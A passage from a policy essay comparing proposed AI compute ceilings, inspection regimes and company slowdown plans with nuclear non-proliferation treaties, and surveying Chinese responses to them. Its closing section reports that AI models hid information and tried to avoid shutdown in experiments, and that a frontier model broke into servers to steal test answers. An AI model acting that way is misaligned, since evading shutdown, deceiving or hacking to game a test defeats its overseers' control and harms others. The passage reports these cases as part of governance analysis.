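Outside assessments differ most over chipmaking. CSET researchers concluded that lithography "remains the critical chokepoint" and that SMEE was still far behind ASML and Japan's Nikon. American Affairs, an American policy journal, reported that Chinese makers of chip tools were reaching the frontier faster and competing strongly abroad. Both can be right, because lithography is only one of many steps in making a chip. The journal also reported that the Chinese industry association had told members to be careful when talking to foreigners, which makes progress harder to check. *Chokepoint Consortium* (Laha, 2023) reports that when Huawei released a 5G phone with a Chinese-made chip in 2023, experts disagreed about how much of a breakthrough it was. By then, the 2022 American chip controls covered the whole country.

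It is hard to say how much of the progress followed from the ZTE shock. Chinese lidar companies had a huge domestic car industry to sell to, and foreign suppliers had not cut China off from lidar. In 2018 one Chinese expert already expected local firms to start level with foreign ones in the next generation of lidar. Electron microscopes have a much smaller market, and laboratories that want to publish in leading journals have good reason to buy the best foreign model.

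The engine that China is developing for its C919 airliner had not completed certification by May 2025, so the plane still flew with Western engines. Even after Chinese regulators approve the new engine, airlines will need American and European regulators to accept it before they can fly it freely in those markets.

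## An AI agency and compute limits compared with the nuclear treaty

In May 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence*, in which three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI. They wrote that this international authority should be able to inspect AI systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. It would cover only projects above some level of capability or computing power. They also suggested a limit on how fast AI capabilities could grow each year. The following month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

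### Treaty designs and company plans

Some researchers have adapted the NPT for AI, as well as the agency that inspects for it. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including several such designs. "NPT+", by Emery-Xu and colleagues, would allow a limited spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and together withhold essential inputs from countries that don't join.

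In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with a preamble modelled on the NPT's. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until it is safe. The United States and China would form the executive council, each with a veto, and could admit other states later. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to large numbers of AI chips.

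American companies made looser proposals in 2026. Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan that included independent testing and an American-led body. In September the three companies were working on a self-regulating body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the United States to lead an international coalition on AI standards, while Washington was tentatively discussing a hotline with China.

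In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-step plan to slow AI development. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. That November, Amodei described the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

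On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they described such limits as a way to keep people in control while AI continues to improve. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check or what the penalty would be.

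### Inspecting, reporting and forbidding

These plans combine three kinds of rule that people often conflate. Inspection rules let an agency find out what laboratories are doing. A reporting threshold requires developers to report large projects to the authorities, after which the projects can go ahead. A ceiling bans such projects.

A compute ceiling can keep a country that is behind in AI from catching up, depending on the exemptions. Inspections may expose the country's secrets, and reporting adds some paperwork, but neither prevents it from catching up.

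Most such rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

| Rule | Operations | What applies above the line |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks |
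| US order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ | The developer had to report the training and its safety tests |
| Scher and colleagues' monitored threshold | 10²² | The developer needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Scher and colleagues' limit for further training of an existing model | 10²³ | Forbidden |
| Scher and colleagues' ceiling for new models | 10²⁴ | Forbidden, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |

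Experts disagree widely about where to set the compute limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, whose ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

### How to count the operations

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, and learns by predicting text that developers have split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a rule of thumb:

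training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models use only part of themselves for any one token, so the formula counts only these active parameters. A model with 1 trillion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about

6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nine times the European threshold, but just under the one in the revoked American order. The formula leaves out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, which can require a lot of extra computation. A rule that didn't cover this training would be easy to evade, so Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for it.

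The main attraction of counting operations is that a developer can estimate them before training starts. The main weakness is that training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match this example model a year later with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to maintain the same safety.

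OpenAI would instead measure perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. This measure would take account of better methods. But before laboratories train a model, they can only forecast its perplexity, and they can compare scores fairly only if every model is tested on the same text.

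### A ceiling of 10²⁶ in three forms

Suppose a treaty sets a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations after the leading laboratory has trained a model with 10²⁷, fifty times as much as the 2 × 10²⁵ used for a follower's best model. In this invented example, the treaty's effect would depend heavily on its exemptions.

| Form of the ceiling | Leader's best model | Follower's best possible model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
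| Binds everyone and covers existing models | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Exempts existing models | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10 |
| Lets licensed laboratories go higher, for example to 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 100 |

A limit on training compute that applies to everyone constrains the leader first. The leader must withdraw its best model, while the follower can keep training larger models until it reaches the limit. Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite, and at that rate the follower would reach the limit in about a year. The leader would still have better methods if it could keep them secret, and it would probably have more chips, so it could run more copies of its model and serve more customers. But a latecomer would fear a treaty that entrenches the leader's advantage, and this kind of limit does the opposite.

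Exempting existing models works much like the NPT's cut-off date for nuclear tests. The leader keeps the models it trained before the cut-off, and nobody may train anything as large again. This privilege is narrower than the NPT's, because the recognised nuclear powers could go on building new weapons. It may also be temporary, because if training methods keep improving threefold a year, a model trained at the ceiling would match the exempt one in a little over two years.

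The draft treaty would prevent this kind of catching up, because it also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues want the ban for safety, since continued research would make their ceiling useless, but the ban would also greatly prolong the exempt models' head start. They concede that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but American companies would keep some of that lead by still using the large models they had already trained. The exemption also depends on early action, because they warn that if dangerous models already exist, governments would have to control their use as well.

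If licensed laboratories may exceed the ceiling, the treaty creates two legal classes, and the gap between them can grow. In the draft treaty, a technical body could license larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. China would therefore be one of the privileged states, as it is under the NPT, and countries such as India would have more reason to complain.

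China would have no such guarantee under the companies' plans. OpenAI's condition of proven safeguards sounds neutral but gives the leading laboratories an advantage, because they reach each limit first and have the most experience of testing powerful models. If they also help write the standards through their own American body, they gain procedural power over everyone else. In August 2026 the White House was already sharing its framework for vetting new models only with selected companies (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

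Americans have raised this objection too. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei had promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was probably trying to reassure American readers, but the promise gives a foreign competitor good reason to expect a plan that favours the leader.

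The companies have accepted some delays themselves. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. These are real sacrifices in a fast-moving industry, though they are easier for a company that is ahead.

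### What slower chips cost the follower

A limit on the total number of operations applies equally to fast and slow chips, since a slow chip just takes longer to do the same calculation. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though large training runs might achieve 40 percent of that.

| Laboratory | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 29 days |
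| 100,000 chips half as fast | 58 days |
| 20,000 chips half as fast | 290 days |

The third laboratory would need more than nine months for work that the first finishes in a month. It would also use more electricity if its chips were less efficient, and a failed run would set it back most of a year. But it could still reach the same compute limit. Without that limit, the first laboratory could spend those nine months training a system ten times larger.

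A universal compute ceiling would reduce the value of a lead in chips, even if export controls stayed in place. The country with slower chips would lose more under a treaty that limited the number of chips without adjusting for their speed. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring computing power in H100-equivalents.

The proposed treaty would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, which explains why the threshold for monitoring is so low.

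### Chips compared with uranium

Nuclear safeguards depend on controlling material that few countries can make. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in military technology, argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no equivalent. They accept that advanced chips come closest, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them with machines from ASML. But smugglers have taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can delay the spread of a general-purpose technology but cannot stop it.

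The contrast between AI chips and uranium is weaker than it sounds. Many countries have natural uranium, but enriching it is difficult and, like chipmaking, requires advanced industrial equipment. Pakistan acquired enrichment technology despite export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten think chip production is easy enough to monitor for now, because only three companies make the special memory that AI chips need and few factories can make the chips.

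Inspectors would have more trouble with chips that buyers already own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Researchers using public sources had matched only 15 percent of all the chips to specific buildings, although they looked only for large sites. Governments could find more with intelligence agencies and compulsory declarations.

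Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size could reach 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months, and the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ in about three days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds were lowered, the search for hidden sites would fail before the monitoring of known sites or new chips. Nuclear inspectors had the same trouble finding Iraq's undeclared sites before 1991.

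Scher and colleagues would answer this with far more intrusive inspections than the NPT requires. A developer planning a run above 10²² operations would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site. Unlike the NPT, the draft would make its most powerful members accept inspection too. The United States and China would each get a close look at the other's best methods, which the country in the lead would find harder to accept.

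### Civilian uses and the spread of knowledge

A ceiling on AI cannot separate civilian from military uses as neatly as the NPT separates power stations from bombs, because the same model can write software, help a doctor and plan a cyberattack. Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses throughout the economy. A country that accepted a low ceiling might therefore give up far more than the NPT's non-nuclear members did. The draft's exemptions for medicine and self-driving cars would reduce this loss, but a foreign government could veto them.

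Nuclear weapons also have what Horowitz and Kahn call binary strategic value, meaning that a country either has them or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes how others treat it. The value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This difference matters for entrenchment. China could accept the NPT with a much smaller arsenal than the American one, partly because a small arsenal can deter an attack. AI has no comparable point at which a country clearly has enough. But second-best AI is still very useful, so a ceiling would not leave a follower with nothing. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call the concept unproven.

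Knowledge spread in the nuclear case too. Hatz cites Ord's finding that Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project. But a country that stole a bomb design still had to make the plutonium, whereas someone who steals a trained AI model needs only enough chips to run it. Many developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. A ceiling on compute could stop a country from training a better model but would do little to take away one it already had.

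### Objections to an "IAEA for AI" and uses of the analogy

Hatz found that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress its problems. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, software changes faster than an international body can respond, and private companies do most of the work on AI. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear weapon could do. Horowitz and Kahn think effort spent on such an agency would do more good in bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that many countries use.

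Their alternative suits ordinary uses of AI better than it suits the danger that worries Scher and colleagues. Aviation standards work because a badly run airline mostly endangers its own passengers and the people below. If one laboratory could lose control of an AI system that threatened everyone, good standards elsewhere would not help much. The case for a nuclear-style treaty therefore depends heavily on how likely such a loss of control is.

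Hatz defends the analogy more modestly, arguing that researchers can learn from nuclear history even where AI is different, by borrowing its ideas about deterrence and stability, studying its failures, and taking ambitious proposals seriously. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks verification could become about as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear arms control if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods early. The review probably makes the analogy look somewhat more useful than it is, because Hatz included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history and left out those that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory.

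One of those failures was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. It would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think it did so because it believed the plan would preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and wanted to keep other countries from getting them. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they agree on what stability would mean.

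By that reasoning, a ceiling would be easier to negotiate once China had caught up than while the United States was ahead. Scher and colleagues think waiting would be dangerous, because better methods and more chips would make the rules harder to enforce. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With a lead that small, the United States would give up less by accepting a ceiling on both countries, though its companies might disagree.

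## What Chinese officials and analysts say about AI restrictions

Chinese officials and analysts have often commented on nuclear analogies for AI and on American plans to slow it down, but explicit comparisons with the NPT, CoCom or the Wassenaar Arrangement seem rare. These names come up more in disputes about chips and export controls. In 2024, for example, the Foreign Ministry accused the United States of wanting to rebuild CoCom. Prominent commentaries on frontier AI tend to complain of "monopoly" or "Cold War thinking" without mentioning a particular embargo or treaty, so it is hard to know whether the writers had that history in mind.

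### Su and Jia on the nuclear analogy

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who teach international affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, briefly mention a treaty in *Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Technology Analogy* (2025). Their main purpose is to stop people from thinking about AI in nuclear terms at all.

Su and Jia object to the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's view that governments should control AI much as they control nuclear technology. They also object to an article by Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who looked to nuclear arms control for ways to prevent an AI arms race. Su and Jia wrongly say that António Guterres took his idea of an international AI agency from Kissinger and Allison. He proposed the agency months before Kissinger and Allison's article came out.

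Su and Jia think nuclear-style controls would keep AI knowledge and resources in a few hands. This would prevent AI from spreading through the whole economy, where most of its value lies. It might widen the "intelligence gap" between those who have the technology and those who do not, and it would hurt innovation because AI research depends heavily on open sharing. They also expect such controls to miss the most serious dangers. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they may not know where it is, but Su and Jia argue that AI regulators and developers are equally ignorant of what will go wrong and where.

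Su and Jia trace the analogy between AI and nuclear technology to two errors, one of which they call the "disruptive technology" error. People observe that both technologies can transform the world and conclude that both need the same treatment. Su and Jia reply that the two are alike mostly in being unlike everything else of their time, which need not make them similar to each other. They also think the comparison is harmful because it quickly turns AI into a matter of national security, which encourages secrecy and makes open-source development look dangerous. In their view, it also draws money and attention away from the next important technology.

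This argument is a good reply to loose comparisons between AI and the atom bomb, but it is weaker against specific proposals. A plan for inspectors to count chips can work even if AI does not resemble a bomb, as long as the chips can be counted. Su and Jia partly concede this when they say regulators should control the important components that let AI spread, instead of its final forms and uses. Nuclear safeguards work in much the same way, with inspectors tracking uranium and plutonium.

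The other error Su and Jia identify is the "Cold War" error of treating US-China relations like US-Soviet relations. The Cold War blocs hardly traded with each other, whereas the Chinese and American economies are closely connected and many other countries now matter too. Su and Jia add that the Cuban missile crisis pushed governments into nuclear arms control, and that AI had not yet caused a comparable scare. They also doubt that export controls can contain algorithms and data as well as they contained nuclear materials.

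Their example is an American rule of January 2025 that would have kept advanced chips and the weights of the best closed models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from China, Russia and North Korea. They write that in past technology blockades, the target replaced foreign products faster and became independent, but they do not say which blockades they mean. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a current case, but admit that its success does not necessarily mean China has broken through the American restrictions.

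Su and Jia warn that describing AI in nuclear terms may remind people of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's limits on nuclear testing by latecomers. Countries would then have more reason to race ahead before anyone agrees on rules.

This is a prediction about how countries in general would behave, and Su and Jia do not present it as a Chinese grievance. Such a grievance would be strange, because China tested a nuclear weapon early enough to gain privileged status under the NPT. If anything, its experience with the treaty suggests that countries benefit from moving quickly.

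Su and Jia also distinguish between people who draw historical analogies in politics because they believe the past resembles the present and people who pick whichever history supports a policy they already want. They accuse American hawks of using the Cold War to support policies they already wanted. They do not ask whether Chinese writers also use history this way, although Chinese newspapers often accuse Americans of Cold War thinking.

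They suggest comparing AI to electricity, the internet and food safety instead of nuclear technology. They also mention the sweetener aspartame because AI, like aspartame, is an ingredient in many other products.

### "Nuclear energy" against "nuclear weapons"

*‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), a July editorial in the state-run Global Times, responded to a New York Times commentary that argued that Americans see frontier AI as something like nuclear weapons, while China treats it more like nuclear energy. Global Times accepted the analogy, calling it interesting though perhaps "not entirely precise", but favored the comparison to nuclear energy.

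The newspaper said that people who think of AI as a weapon assume that only a monopoly can keep them safe and that any progress by another country is a loss for their own. It blamed this attitude for American chip controls and the growing suspicion of open-source models. People who think of AI as energy, it said, accept that it is risky but manage the risk through common standards, cooperation and safety rules. The newspaper cited China's release of open models such as Kimi K3 as proof that China thinks of AI as energy.

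This contrast is flawed because civilian nuclear energy has never been an open technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which China belongs, controls exports of civilian equipment, and a country that buys a reactor normally has to accept inspectors. If governments treated AI like nuclear energy, they would have export lists, conditions of sale and a supplier club, all of which Global Times opposes. The editorial did not mention any of these or the NPT.

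Global Times also claimed that history shows an exclusive, zero-sum attitude is unsustainable, but again gave no example. The editorial borrowed its nuclear metaphor from an American newspaper, so it is better read as an argument about openness than as evidence of what Chinese editors remember about arms control.

### The replies to Amodei in September 2026

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September was easier for Chinese critics to attack. In it, he set out a plan for slowing AI down, but he also warned that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China.

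Global Times responded the next day that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave a milder response on 14 September, saying that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, as reported in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

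It is less clear what the Commerce Ministry was criticizing. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. ABC News instead connects the ministry's criticism to American claims that Chinese companies had copied the abilities of American models by training on their outputs, a practice known as distillation. The ministry said that many AI companies did this and that the United States wanted to monopolize the industry.

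Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. According to Stan's summary, one of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, said that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while asking for restrictions that would slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) states the suspected commercial motive in its headline.

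Xiang drew the evidence for this argument from Amodei's own essay, not from history. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, raised the same problem with ABC News, asking what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power. Amodei's supporters could answer that a country can slow down only if it has a comfortable lead. That might persuade American readers, but it gives China little reason to accept the chip controls, since their purpose is to keep China well behind.

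On 16 September the People's Daily published a commentary under Zhong Sheng, a pen name it often uses for foreign policy. According to AsiaOne's *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026), the commentary focused on distillation. It accused the United States of "naked double standards", saying that American companies distil Chinese models too and call it normal practice. It also said China was willing to hold constructive and professional discussions.

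In 2026 the People's Daily wrote that AI was "not a monopoly of great powers" and that the United States wanted a monopoly over the industry. Beijing had used the same word in its July 1963 statement on the test ban, which accused three powers of trying to consolidate their nuclear monopoly. The shared word alone is poor evidence that the author was thinking of the test ban, because governments and companies everywhere complain of monopolies and AsiaOne's account of the article mentions no treaty.

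People in the Chinese AI industry can come to the same fear without using any of these terms. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Liu imagined a future in which a few companies control most resources and everyone else makes do with "feeble AI". He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best models, and especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His reasons concerned present-day companies and the race that was making his own skills obsolete.

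### Rules, exports and "ecosystem lock-in"

Around the time of a Dutch-hosted summit on military AI, the Chinese academics Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) wrote in a Tsinghua University report that the United States and Europe were using "soft rules" to build up their own advantage. Soft rules are declarations and codes of good practice that are not legally binding. The complaint is that the countries that write the first codes can make their own practices the standard.

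In *Beyond Dualism* (2025), a theory of AI risk and cooperation, Peking University scholar Qi Haotian says that the United States frequently restricts China and tries to strengthen a one-sided advantage. Zhou Li (2026) goes further in an essay published by a Beijing reading society, accusing Washington of using export controls, a technology blockade and a monopoly on standards to turn its technical lead into global hegemony.

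Xue Lan heads an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua. In an October 2026 article for the newspaper Guangming Daily, Xue Lan (2026) criticised both export controls and the American policy of "full-stack" AI exports, meaning sales of chips, models and software as one package. Xue argued that the United States was trying to build an exclusive alliance and replace the coordination of rules with "ecosystem lock-in", in which countries that bought the whole package would find it hard to switch to another supplier.

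Xue worries partly about what the United States will sell to everyone else, whereas CoCom's members tried to stay ahead by refusing to sell. Knowing only about the 1950s embargo would not lead someone to this objection. It resembles a company's ordinary worries about a competitor with a popular operating system.

### What Liao Fan borrowed from non-proliferation

Liao Fan directs the Institute of World Economics and Politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state research organisation. On 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei's essay, Liao Fan (2026) published an article in Guangming Daily that recommended learning from the nuclear non-proliferation regime. ChinaTechNews (2026), an English-language website, summarised it under the headline *Treat AI Like Nukes*.

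The headline badly overstates what Liao wrote. Liao divided the dangers of AI into faults in the systems themselves and harm that spreads when people misuse them. For faults such as bias and false answers, Liao recommended better technology and stronger supervision of the industry. Liao mentioned non-proliferation in one clause about misuse by terrorists and international criminal gangs, who can use open models or pay for access to commercial ones. Liao suggested that governments could share more information about these groups and draw on the non-proliferation regime in exploring new ways to cooperate.

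Liao opposed using "security" as an excuse to limit another country's legitimate right to develop AI. Liao also accused a few developed countries of Cold War thinking and of building a "monopoly" around algorithms, computing power and data, but did not mention giving some countries rights that others would lack.

These positions are compatible because measures against terrorists need not divide states into two classes, as the NPT does. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. Liao does not mention the resolution, but a critic of great-power privilege could accept borrowing from measures like it.

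Open models pose a harder problem. Liao lists them among the tools terrorists could use, while China promotes them as its gift to developing countries. A strict system against misuse might have to restrict who can download the most capable models, many of which are Chinese.

Other Chinese experts have been working on the same danger. In March 2026 Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published *Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security*, a collection of six papers. The collection followed discussions in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. One paper is about whether China and the United States can curb such misuse together.

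### Red lines and a hotline

The Tsinghua centre and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019. In September 2026, two participants published proposals that Reuters described as "nuclear-style safeguards" (*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack the systems that control them. He also wanted to protect power grids, banks and hospitals, and to set up a military hotline for incidents involving AI. If one country's defensive system reacted automatically to suspicious activity and the other country took this for an attack, the first government could use the hotline to explain that it had not ordered the operation. Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful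 human control" so that the two governments could not use the term for different practices. His American counterpart, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure.

These ideas come from efforts to avoid accidental nuclear war, and are closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to the NPT. They would not stop anyone from training a better model, so they would not keep a trailing country behind. That is probably why a Chinese expert can recommend them without the usual warnings about monopoly.

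Qi Haotian expects countries that distrust each other to cooperate against serious dangers that are easy to identify, and to compete when serious dangers are hard to identify. This theory fits this case quite well, because the danger of letting a machine launch a nuclear missile is obvious, while it is much harder to agree on when a more capable model becomes dangerous.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, but China does treat AI partly as an arms control subject. According to AsiaOne, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles, is responsible for AI. Chinese diplomats who work on AI are therefore likely to know the history of the test ban and the NPT, whether or not they mention it in public. The hotline might also work badly, since Chinese officials did not answer American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the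 United States in February 2023.

### The argument from past experience to entrenchment

No single author sets out the whole argument that China's past gives it reason to expect AI restrictions to entrench the leaders. It is possible to put it together from several of them:

| Premise | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Countries that led in a strategic technology have tried to stop others from catching up | Unnamed Chinese observers quoted by Geopolitechs; Su and Jia, in passing |
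| The United States leads in frontier AI and wants to stay ahead | Xiang; Qi Haotian; Zhou Li |
| American safety proposals serve that aim, at least in part | Global Times, in its editorial on Amodei; Xiao, by implication |
| The restrictions would burden followers more than leaders, or the leaders would write them | Xiang, on chips; Zhu and Su, on soft rules; Xue, on export controls and lock-in |

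If all four premises are true, it is reasonable to expect limits on frontier AI to preserve the American lead. The analysts Global Times interviewed about the American slowdown debate reached roughly this conclusion. They did not need the premise about the past, because a Chinese official who had never heard of CoCom could infer the same conclusion from the other three.

History is most useful as evidence for the claim about motives, since nobody can observe Amodei's motives directly. Kennedy wanted the test ban partly to hold China back, and American officials tried to keep Chinese chip factories two generations behind. But the people who want to slow AI in 2026 are mostly company leaders and researchers, and some of them want limits that their own government has rejected. The record of earlier administrations is weak evidence of whether those people are sincere.

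History is much less help in judging the claim about effects, because a restriction's effects depend on its terms. Xiang's criticism is convincing about chip controls, which directly slow Chinese laboratories. It does not apply to a compute ceiling that covers every country and every existing model, since that would constrain whoever is ahead first. Chinese commentators often discuss slowdown plans and chip controls as one package, which is understandable when Amodei proposes them together. As a result, few of them say what they would think of an equal ceiling without the chip controls.

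The argument also depends on China being on the losing side of an AI treaty. It was in that position under CoCom, but a treaty negotiated between Washington and Beijing might favour China, as the NPT did. Chinese officials usually avoid this problem by speaking for developing countries, which are far behind in AI. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, cites World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of AI venture capital.

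Some of the same sources also deny that restrictions work. Global Times says that American technology controls have failed to contain China, and Su and Jia say that blockades make their targets more independent. If they are right, China should worry less about entrenchment. Both claims could still be true if restrictions delay China for some years but permanently hurt countries that cannot build their own industry. The sources do not say this, however. The next section examines whether past restrictions had such effects.

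This history may also have shaped what China asks for. China wants a central role for the United Nations and a say in the rules, much as Zhou Enlai wanted a conference of all countries in 1963. In July 2026 it also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. A country that remembered being left out of the test ban talks would want these things, but so would any large country with many friends among developing states and a growing AI industry. The demands therefore don't show whether the history influenced China's position.

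### Chinese warnings about losing control

Chinese leaders are suspicious of American motives, but they still talk about the danger that people could lose control of AI. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI also produced Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so it has an interest in collecting encouraging quotations, but this one matches what Chinese sources report.

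The Qiushi article of November 2026 is more explicit. Its author, under the pen name Qing Yuan, wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Zhou Li describes experiments in which some models hid information or tried to avoid shutdown. Xue Lan cites a real incident from July 2026, in which a foreign frontier model broke into an open-source platform's servers to steal the answers to a test.

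These warnings deserve some weight because they were written in Chinese for domestic readers. A diplomat speaking abroad might mention loss of control to appear responsible, but that motive is less likely in a journal that instructs party officials. Opinions varied, though. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had accepted the danger but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near future.

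The tone is also quite different from that of Su and Jia, who wanted experts to calm the public and not focus every discussion on superintelligence and doomsday. They were writing in 2025, and a lot had happened by the time the Qiushi article came out, including the incident that Xue describes.

Qing Yuan still attacked the same American policies as everyone else. The article accuses "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing export controls and of bypassing the United Nations to form exclusive clubs. It says there is no mature experience of governance to copy, because AI develops unlike any existing technology. This would rule out copying the NPT, although the article does not name it. In discussing help for developing countries, the article urges countries to avoid a "new historical injustice" in AI, which implies an older injustice that it does not identify.

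Qing Yuan recommends much milder measures than the passage about human survival might lead a reader to expect. Qing Yuan says governments should monitor the technology, build early-warning systems and keep AI under human control. Because trust is low, they should begin with uncontroversial projects in climate forecasting, public health and disaster relief. Qing Yuan does not suggest limiting how powerful a model anyone may train. The most likely explanation is that the Chinese government wants to reduce the danger without accepting limits that could leave China behind.

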